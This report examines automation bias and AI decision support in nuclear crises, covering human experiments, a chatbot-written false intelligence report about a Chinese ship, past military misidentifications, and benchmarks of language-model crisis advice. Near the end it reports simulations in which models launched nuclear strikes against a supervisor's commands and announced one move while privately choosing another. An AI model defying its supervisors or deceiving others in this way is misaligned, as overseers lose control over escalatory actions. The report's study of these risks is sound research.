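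In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them. In their hypothetical example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets this as hostile preparation. A system that finds more true facts also gives tired people more to misread. Checking the facts would not help in this case, because the software has made no error.

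### Cadets and the general public

The largest experiment on the subject, reported by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), used a 2022 survey to test 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

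In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured and a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

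The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could verify the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, including those with correct advice, and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

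One possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. But the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't fully explain it.

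Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI helped, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were more positive than the public about AI's benefits, but on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. The three years between the surveys may also matter. The researchers argue that the task depends little on technology, which seems right, but by 2025 many students had presumably used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

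The cadets' advantage did not extend to algorithm aversion. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, compared with 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing one error does not automatically reduce the other. That is plausible, but these percentages may overstate the aversion, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The 702 participants each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them. That makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice, and the analysis covers 1,592. People who were right from the start and kept their answer may therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, rather than because they distrust the machine.

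Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the matched public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, and it is sensible to trust tested systems more. But in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing from relying on it. An officer with the same habit could be misled by an assurance that a warning system had passed its tests, if those tests had not covered the situation the officer faced.

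Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made only a small difference in either group, and that difference was not statistically significant. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a readiness to follow advice from any source, the possibility that the missile experiment left open.

### Distrust in a tabletop exercise

Players in a nuclear command exercise described by Wehsener and colleagues showed the opposite tendency. The Institute for Security and Technology designed the tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions, for a study published in February 2023. Specialists in AI and policy acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI's role grew over the rounds as countries adopted it, merged their data streams, fed the merged data into a decision-support tool, faced attacks on that tool and finally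 considered targeting software.

The players expressed more confidence in human sources than in machine ones. The organisers did not measure the difference, but they recommend measuring it.

This may not have been algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine that is more accurate than the alternative. The players complained that they lacked comprehensive accuracy statistics and information about testing, and they worried that an enemy might have poisoned the data. It is reasonable to be cautious about an untested system under attack. However, the policy specialists tended to distrust a system more when it was harder to understand, which is a poor guide to how often it is wrong.

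Some players observed that officials have learned how much to doubt a human source but have no such experience with algorithms. Several others warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of intelligence from human sources. Their objection deserves more attention, because preferring the human source is right only if it is more accurate.

The players' trust also varied with the tool's task. They had few objections to a tool for limiting casualties, but one that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial. Some were willing to keep AI systems running during the crisis to measure their accuracy, but not to use them. Ignoring the output may be difficult, since an alarming estimate can influence even people who mean to disregard it.

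### Confident speakers and clean displays

Leaders and their advisers work in groups, which can make an AI error harder to challenge. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop of the European Leadership Network, a pan-European security organisation. The participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers.

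Each group went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI prompts that flagged where bias might enter a decision. The findings are participants' reflections rather than measured effects. Participants had also practised the same crisis twice before the third round, so any improvement in that round would be hard to attribute to the prompts.

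The most useful finding is that groups trusted the AI selectively. They treated its output as confirmation when it matched what they already thought, but were more likely to set it aside than to explore it when it contradicted them. The same people could therefore show automation bias and algorithm aversion in one crisis, and averaging their trust would hide both.

This combination is bad for nuclear warning because leaders who already fear an attack would accept a false alarm and dismiss software that correctly identified it as false. Bayes' rule implies that giving more credence to an expected warning can be reasonable. But if people also check expected warnings less carefully, they will be least likely to question false alarms when tension is highest.

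Rank makes dissent even harder. The workshop groups deferred to people who spoke confidently or seemed technically expert, and participants thought it socially risky to reopen a question once a provisional consensus had formed. One said that "doctrines are rarely challenged during crises especially when coming from figures of authority." A junior officer who doubted an AI assessment during the president's briefing would have to contradict both the assessment and the head of Strategic Command.

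Participants also noticed that graphs, sliders and confidence intervals made the output seem credible even when nobody could see how the system had reached it. The timing of the output could also redirect a group's attention. An apparently precise low probability of conflict could be as harmful as a high one, because leaders might respond with riskier moves.

*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a theoretical paper for a British international studies conference, argues that AI decision support may systematically push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions and creating an illusion of certainty. Automation bias amplifies whatever error the machine makes, including false reassurance, so a consistent push towards escalation would need another cause, such as a system that errs towards alarm, or leaders who fear missing a real attack more than overreacting to a false alarm. Participants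 in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought that leaders do have that fear.

### Why the results differ

The experiments asked people to do quite different things, and told them different amounts about the AI.

| Participants | What they knew of the AI's record | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the missile scenario, reliable AI | It had given four good assessments | 31.4% launched on a false warning |
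| Volunteers in the missile scenario, AI with one failure | It had given one clearly bad assessment | 9.1% launched, about the same as without AI |
| Young adults identifying aircraft | A description of its testing | Switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials |
| West Point cadets identifying aircraft | A description of its testing | Switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials |
| Advisers in the tabletop exercise | Little, and they asked for more | Expressed more confidence in human sources |

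Seeing a mistake is the best-supported explanation, because the two AI groups in the missile scenario differed only in whether they had seen one. The role of expertise is less certain, because the cadets differed from the public in training, skill at the task and survey year, and the comparison doesn't show which of these protected them.

The difference in task may explain much of the contrast with the tabletop exercise. The volunteers and cadets used AI as a tool to judge a threat or identify an aircraft. In the exercise, participants discussed AI itself, and AI researchers in the room asked awkward questions. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without those researchers. People can also express distrust of a machine during a long discussion and still follow it when they have ten seconds to decide.

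None of the experiments had real stakes, and higher stakes could either reduce or increase reliance on the machine. Tao points out that people who rely on a machine to save effort would presumably try much harder in a real nuclear crisis. But real crises also bring more stress and more complicated data, and operators might have years of good experience with a system rather than four rounds.

### Weighing deaths

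Leaders can also judge the warning correctly and still decide badly, because the consequences they must weigh are hard to imagine. One such difficulty is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of people who suffer. Slovic and Lin illustrate it with survey experiments from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) on nearly 3,000 Americans.

Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent supported it, compared with 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill two million.

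Participants later reconsidered their answers while comparing both strikes side by side. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, most of it for the smaller strike. Killing 100,000 people apparently looked more acceptable next to killing two million. Some of the shift could have come from answering a second time.

The survey did not involve AI, and participants received clear casualty figures. It is relevant to decision-support software, which may one day propose strike options. An accurate list that included one enormous strike could make a smaller nuclear strike look moderate, and an officer checking the list would find nothing false. Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information alone cannot ensure that leaders give proper weight to the suffering it represents.

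### From volunteers to commanders and presidents

Cadets are a reasonable stand-in for junior officers, and a weaker one for warning crews. Cadets and crews both have military training and follow procedures. But the cadets were mostly in their early twenties, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Serving crews know their sensors much better, which should help them spot an implausible output, but they might also have watched the same software be right for years. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with enlisted leaders and with officers in mid-career and later.

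The volunteers in the missile scenario are less like the people they represent, since 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. Their launch rate is not a forecast of what a president would do, and Tao notes that high-level decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. The comparison between the groups is more informative than any single rate because it shows that a machine's recent record can change a decision even when the evidence stays the same.

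The gap is wider for heads of state. The volunteers and cadets saw advice labeled as AI on a screen, alongside the evidence. A president would hear a senior officer on a conference call and might never learn that software had produced part of the assessment. Distrust of AI would not protect the president in that case, because the president would be deciding whether to trust the officer.

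## The Chinese ship report of 2026 and earlier military misreadings

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that a chatbot had helped to write. The officials who acted on the report apparently learned about the chatbot only just before the boarding. The report is the clearest public example so far of a false AI claim reaching people who could start a fight with a nuclear-armed state, although it was about the ship's cargo rather than missile warning.

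### What CNN reported

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special forces in the Pacific.

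Schuler (2026) describes what happened in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its list of cargo). The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified what the ship was carrying. The analyst then had AI rewrite these findings in the usual format for intelligence reports.

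The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

### Four anonymous sources

CNN's account relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, who did not all confirm every detail. In the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described the boarding party. One of those two and a third person said that aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

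Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's requests for comment, and no official account or correction appears to be public. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter from Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asking the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) to investigate. The letter is weak confirmation, because it cites public reports and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination". Warner and Reed are the top Democrats on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees, so they may know more than they wrote.

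CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The analyst's question and the chatbot's exact answer are not public.

Without these details, it is hard to say what kind of error the chatbot made. It may have invented the components, as the word "hallucination" implies. It may have misread a real item, since some pumps, valves and high-strength metals have civilian uses but can also help enrich uranium. Or it may have linked an intercept about one ship to the manifest of another. Officials found the mistake by checking the underlying intelligence, which suggests that the intelligence did not support the claim. The chatbot is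 therefore less likely to have accurately summarised a false intercept.

The claim about nearly starting a war is harder to assess. CNN's reporters wrote that any American operation against a Chinese vessel could have escalated into armed conflict. That seems right, but a similar confrontation in 1993 ended peacefully. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals, which made China furious. The case also shows that American intelligence could badly misjudge a Chinese ship's cargo without using a chatbot. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than the *Yinhe* search, because a few frightened people on deck could have started shooting before either government knew about the mistake.

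### Where a check could have worked

At least six points in the sequence offered a chance to catch the error. Only the last check is known to have taken place.

| Stage | A check that could have worked | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot combines open sources and intercepts | The software shows which source supports each statement | Nothing about how the chatbot presented its sources |
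| The chatbot identifies nuclear components | The analyst reads the original material, or asks a specialist in nuclear equipment | The identification went into the report |
| AI drafts the report | A second analyst compares each claim with its source | Nothing about any review before release |
| The report circulates | Readers ask who identified the cargo, and from what | No sign that anyone learned of the chatbot at this stage |
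| The military plans an interception | Planners review the original evidence before sending forces | Aircraft took off before officials found the error |
| The boarding is imminent | Officials re-examine the underlying intelligence | They did so and stopped the operation |

The earliest checks were the easiest. Reading the intelligence on one ship's manifest might have taken the analyst an hour. By the last stage, officials had to halt an armed operation with aircraft already in the air, and a slightly slower review would have come too late.

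It is unclear what prompted that final review. If the military always re-examines the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though late. The episode is more alarming if the review happened only because one official was suspicious, since the outcome was then mostly luck. An inspector general could find out fairly easily which it was.

The report combined open sources and intercepts, which may have made it more convincing than it should have been. A reader might have assumed that the two kinds of source confirmed each other, when a single chatbot had read both and drawn one conclusion.

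### How a standard format hid the chatbot

According to Schuler, the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers had good reason to trust the format, because it used to be a rough sign that a trained person had read the evidence and spent time writing the report. AI can now produce the same layout and tone in seconds, whether or not anyone has read the evidence.

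Suppose the chatbot's identification had a 60 per cent chance of being right, while reports in the standard format are right 90 per cent of the time. A commander who knew about the chatbot would put the chance of nuclear components at 60 per cent, but one who saw only the finished report would put it at 90 per cent and might send aircraft because of the higher estimate.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate the underlying information from their own judgments. A report that followed the directive would have made clear that the claim about nuclear components was an inference, and who or what had drawn it. It is not publicly known whether the directive applied to the ship report.

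Intelligence reports also lost information about their sources before AI was used. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that American claims about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made them up. A Pentagon intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports without establishing whether he was truthful. CIA officials then failed to tell Secretary of State Colin Powell about serious doubts about Curveball before Powell presented the claims to the United Nations. The claims looked better supported at each step, although nobody had added evidence.

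Something similar, though much less serious, happened to CNN's story within two days. Feng attributed the words "entirely false" to "CNN's sources", though CNN had attributed them to one source. The summary at the top of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributed the mistaken identification to the analyst, though CNN had attributed it to the chatbot. These changes are small, but they would give readers of the later articles a different idea of how strong the evidence is and what went wrong.

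Shanahan's proposal that officials disclose any use of generative AI would have helped here, although a simple label might not be enough. The analyst used AI to put findings into a standard layout, which is fairly harmless if the findings are correct, and also to decide what a ship was carrying, which is much riskier. An "AI-assisted" label would cover both uses, and readers would soon ignore it if it appeared on every report. Linking each important claim to the intercept or document behind it would be more useful, because readers could then check the claim without knowing anything about the software.

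### Was it automation bias?

Automation bias may explain the first mistake, when the analyst accepted the chatbot's identification of the cargo. But it isn't known whether the analyst looked at any other evidence. Still believing the chatbot after reading the manifest would be a different error from never reading it.

Recent research makes either version plausible. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes work at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. They sometimes relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with users made them more confident, "bringing them no closer to the truth". If the analyst already suspected the ship and asked a leading question, the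 chatbot may have repeated the suspicion in more authoritative language. But neither study tested intelligence analysts, and the analyst's question is not public.

The diagnosis fits everyone else involved less well. The officers who planned the interception could hardly have trusted a machine too much if they did not know one had identified the cargo. They trusted a colleague's report, as officers have to every day. Training them to be wary of AI would have made no difference unless it had made them suspect every report.

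Time pressure is also a weaker explanation here than in a missile warning. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so the military probably had hours or days to check the report. It may have had less time if the ship was close to port, but nothing public indicates this.

The lack of verification explains more of the sequence. CNN reported that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon's principles require AI to be traceable and reliable, but they are too general to require an analyst to open the manifest before naming the cargo. If a second person had been required to do so, the error would probably have gone no further, however much the analyst trusted the chatbot.

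The senators blame a policy of putting speed first. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The senators say it treats governance requirements as obstacles. They also criticise the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on AI in national security. Shen Yi of Fudan University similarly complained to the Global Times that speed was taking precedence over verification. Their explanation is plausible, but no one has shown that the strategy or the revocation affected this analyst. Special Operations Command Pacific may have had a sound rule that the analyst broke.

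The senators also want tradecraft standards to ensure that no circulated intelligence contains AI-generated errors. No standard could guarantee that, and human analysts have never avoided all errors either. A more realistic rule would require someone to check the original evidence before forces move against another nuclear power, whether a person or an AI wrote the report.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

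Official inquiries thoroughly investigated two older cases in which people misread a machine's output or were misled by it. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

Its Aegis system, which combined radar tracking with weapons control, had the right information. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US military, found from the ship's recorded data that the airliner was climbing steadily in its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards them and gaining speed. An operator had briefly picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. Fogarty concluded that some of the crew then unconsciously distorted the data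 to fit what they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment".

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the investigation that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He also noted that the ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time. Crew members had to read it from smaller displays and call it out, so the captain heard that the aircraft was descending while the computer recorded a climb. More trust in the computer, or a better display, might have saved the airliner.

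Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, a machine made an error and its operators believed it. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew, who had about one minute to decide whether to fire, believed the classification and thought they were under attack.

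The Tornado's identification equipment was also probably not working, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily get a wider view of the airspace. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But the crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system, and had barely been prepared for false alarms. In another engagement on 2 April, a Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 Hornet as a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

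The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles there, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

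Automation bias fits the Patriot case fairly well, though the crew had been taught to behave as they did and had little other evidence to consult. It does not fit the *Vincennes* case, where people overrode correct data. Both crews knew they were dealing with a computer's output and could look at it. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had been used or what it had been given, so better displays or training in how to read them would not have helped.

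### The Minab school strike

The senators' letter discusses both the ship report and an American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. It cites public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. AI's role in the strike is much less certain than its role in CNN's account of the ship.

The evidence for outdated data is fairly good. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from old intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied that intelligence without updating it to show the school. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a missed note that identified one target as a school. If that note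 existed, someone in the government had the correct information, but it did not reach the people who approved the strike.

There is also good evidence that AI helped to find targets in the wider campaign. Multiple sources told CNN that tools such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). But there is no public evidence that AI selected or approved this target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blame humans. These sources are anonymous too, and some may have an interest in defending the software or the people who bought it.

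Human error and AI error could both have been involved. People may have failed to update a database, software may have turned the outdated entry into a target, and a busy officer may have approved it. In that case, the software would have processed its input correctly, and a more accurate model using the same database would have produced the same coordinates.

AI could also have contributed indirectly by producing targets faster than people could check them. *The Washington Post*, cited by *Air Force Times*, reported that in the first 24 hours software generated hundreds of coordinates and enabled the United States to hit more than 1,000 targets. If a careful check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so the real burden may have been lighter. But skilled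 people were scarce. Shanahan told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the accuracy of the Minab target. Without an answer, it is unclear whether the strike was an AI failure.

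## What language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

The chatbot in the Chinese ship case supplied a false fact. Decision-support software can also recommend actions, and a recommendation may be dangerous even when all the facts behind it are correct. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by placing language models in simulated crises and recording what they choose.

In one study, 95 per cent of games between language models reportedly involved nuclear use. In a much larger test, models recommended nuclear use in under 1 per cent of answers. But the models in the first study played national leaders trying to win, while those in the second advised a leader by choosing from a list. Neither study shows what a human leader would do after reading a model's advice.

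### How the experiments work

The experimenter describes a crisis, gives the model a role, and either lists actions to choose from or asks for a free-text answer. Language models generate words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness. The experimenter therefore runs the same prompt many times and scores the answers.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues started this line of work in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design Rivera's team used. Copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike, so it takes 30 peaceful steps to cancel out one strike. The scores are the designers' judgments, so readers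 can learn little from an average unless they also know which actions produced it.

All five models in Rivera's study escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. Later studies changed the task as well as the models, so it is hard to say whether newer models are more or less aggressive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Those models were acting on their own rather than advising.

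### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The best evidence on what language models advise comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the rest cover arms control, other countries' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They put each prompt to eight models five times, producing 380,560 responses.

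Each model had the role of an adviser on nuclear decisions and had to recommend exactly one listed action. The escalation scenarios offered five: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons, on the grounds that a first strike would be disproportionate and a purely conventional response might not deter more attacks.

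Many human strategists might give the same advice. The benchmark has no correct answers, so the figures below are not error rates.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
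| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

A model answering at random would choose one of the two nuclear options 40 per cent of the time, and all eight models chose them much less often. On average, they recommended nuclear threats about 18 times as often as nuclear use. The threats seem the more realistic concern, because a leader might accept advice to threaten much more readily than advice to launch, and a threat can still start a cycle of escalation.

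The menu affects these numbers. Four of its five options are escalatory, and it leaves out private messages, consulting allies and asking for more information. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. They usually proposed a mix of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Of the 40 alternatives they proposed across all subjects, only one had a nuclear element.

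The benchmark also has no human baseline. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 wargame between the United States and China in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That wargame had no nuclear options, so it is unclear whether experts would also threaten nuclear force less often than models in the benchmark's scenarios.

A model's behaviour in a crisis did not reliably predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control in 54 per cent of answers, more often than five of the other seven models. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

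### Differences between countries

The models gave different advice on the same crisis depending on which country they were advising. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 per cent each for Russia and France, 12 per cent for China and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM did so in 55 per cent of its answers for North Korea.

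Some of these differences may reflect real policy. Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and models advising China sometimes cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call them bias. But an American analyst might ask a similar model what North Korea is likely to do next. If the model associates the country's name with nuclear threats, its forecast could be alarming even when the reported events are not.

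An earlier benchmark of foreign-policy crises found a different pattern, with some models more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than to advise Russia or China to do so. Jensen and his colleague Yasir Atalan summarised this finding in May 2026 in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. The benchmark used older models and conventional crises, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they are a reason to doubt that models have one fixed national bias.

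The article also warned about Chinese models, reporting that DeepSeek had recommended nuclear use more than 10 per cent of the time in a follow-up study and that DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to favour building nuclear weapons. In the full benchmark, DeepSeek's nuclear-use rate was 0.75 per cent, and the models did not differ significantly on building weapons. ERNIE, also a Chinese model, had the lowest combined rate of nuclear threats and use. The later results don't support a general warning about Chinese models, and they deserve more weight because the scenarios and responses behind them have been published.

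### Asking the same question again

All five runs gave the same answer on 43 per cent of escalation prompts. Even a fairly consistent model could produce this result. If a model gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five runs would agree on about 44 per cent of prompts.

The size of the disagreements is more worrying. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and on 11 per cent they included both a nuclear option and no escalation. An officer who asked once would see a confident answer and no sign that asking again might have produced the opposite.

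DeepSeek was the least consistent model, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Its high rate of nuclear answers therefore partly reflects inconsistency. But more consistent models do not necessarily recommend nuclear use less often, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended it most often.

Language models still give inconsistent advice when they answer in free text. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) compared the meaning of repeated answers from five models and found that every model's answers varied by much more than phrasing. Answers varied less when the question was about a specific incident rather than the crisis in general, which suggests that officers would get more consistent advice by asking narrow questions.

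Adding sentences to the prompt had smaller effects in the benchmark. A warning of a threat to national survival, combined with a mention of a strategic nuclear strike, raised the nuclear-option rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT and GLM. The rate did not change significantly for the other five models.

Language had a much larger effect in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Nine models advised an imaginary country, Alpha, in the last round of a board game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese.

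Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet to write its analysis in either English or Japanese. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Translation of the prompt cannot explain this gap, because the prompt was in English both times. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English had raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, which shows that harmless-looking instructions can have a large effect.

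Sonnet often mentioned moral cost and human lives when reasoning in Japanese. Even in English, it launched in only one of the 13 runs in which it mentioned such concerns, compared with 11 of the 17 in which it did not. This doesn't prove that mentioning them caused the restraint, but it is a reason to test whether including expected deaths in the prompt changes the advice. The effect of language was not universal, since five of the nine models launched in most runs whichever language was used.

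### Models playing national leaders

The 95 per cent figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

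According to Payne, models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons aimed at military targets, in 95 per cent of games, and 76 per cent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95 per cent as the figure for nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and threats.

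The figure for actual nuclear use may be too high. Payne's scale assigns 450 to tactical use and 850 to a strategic threat, and he counts any game that reached 450 or more as nuclear use. A model that jumped straight to the threat would be counted as having used nuclear weapons even if it never fired one. In one game, Claude chose the strategic threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

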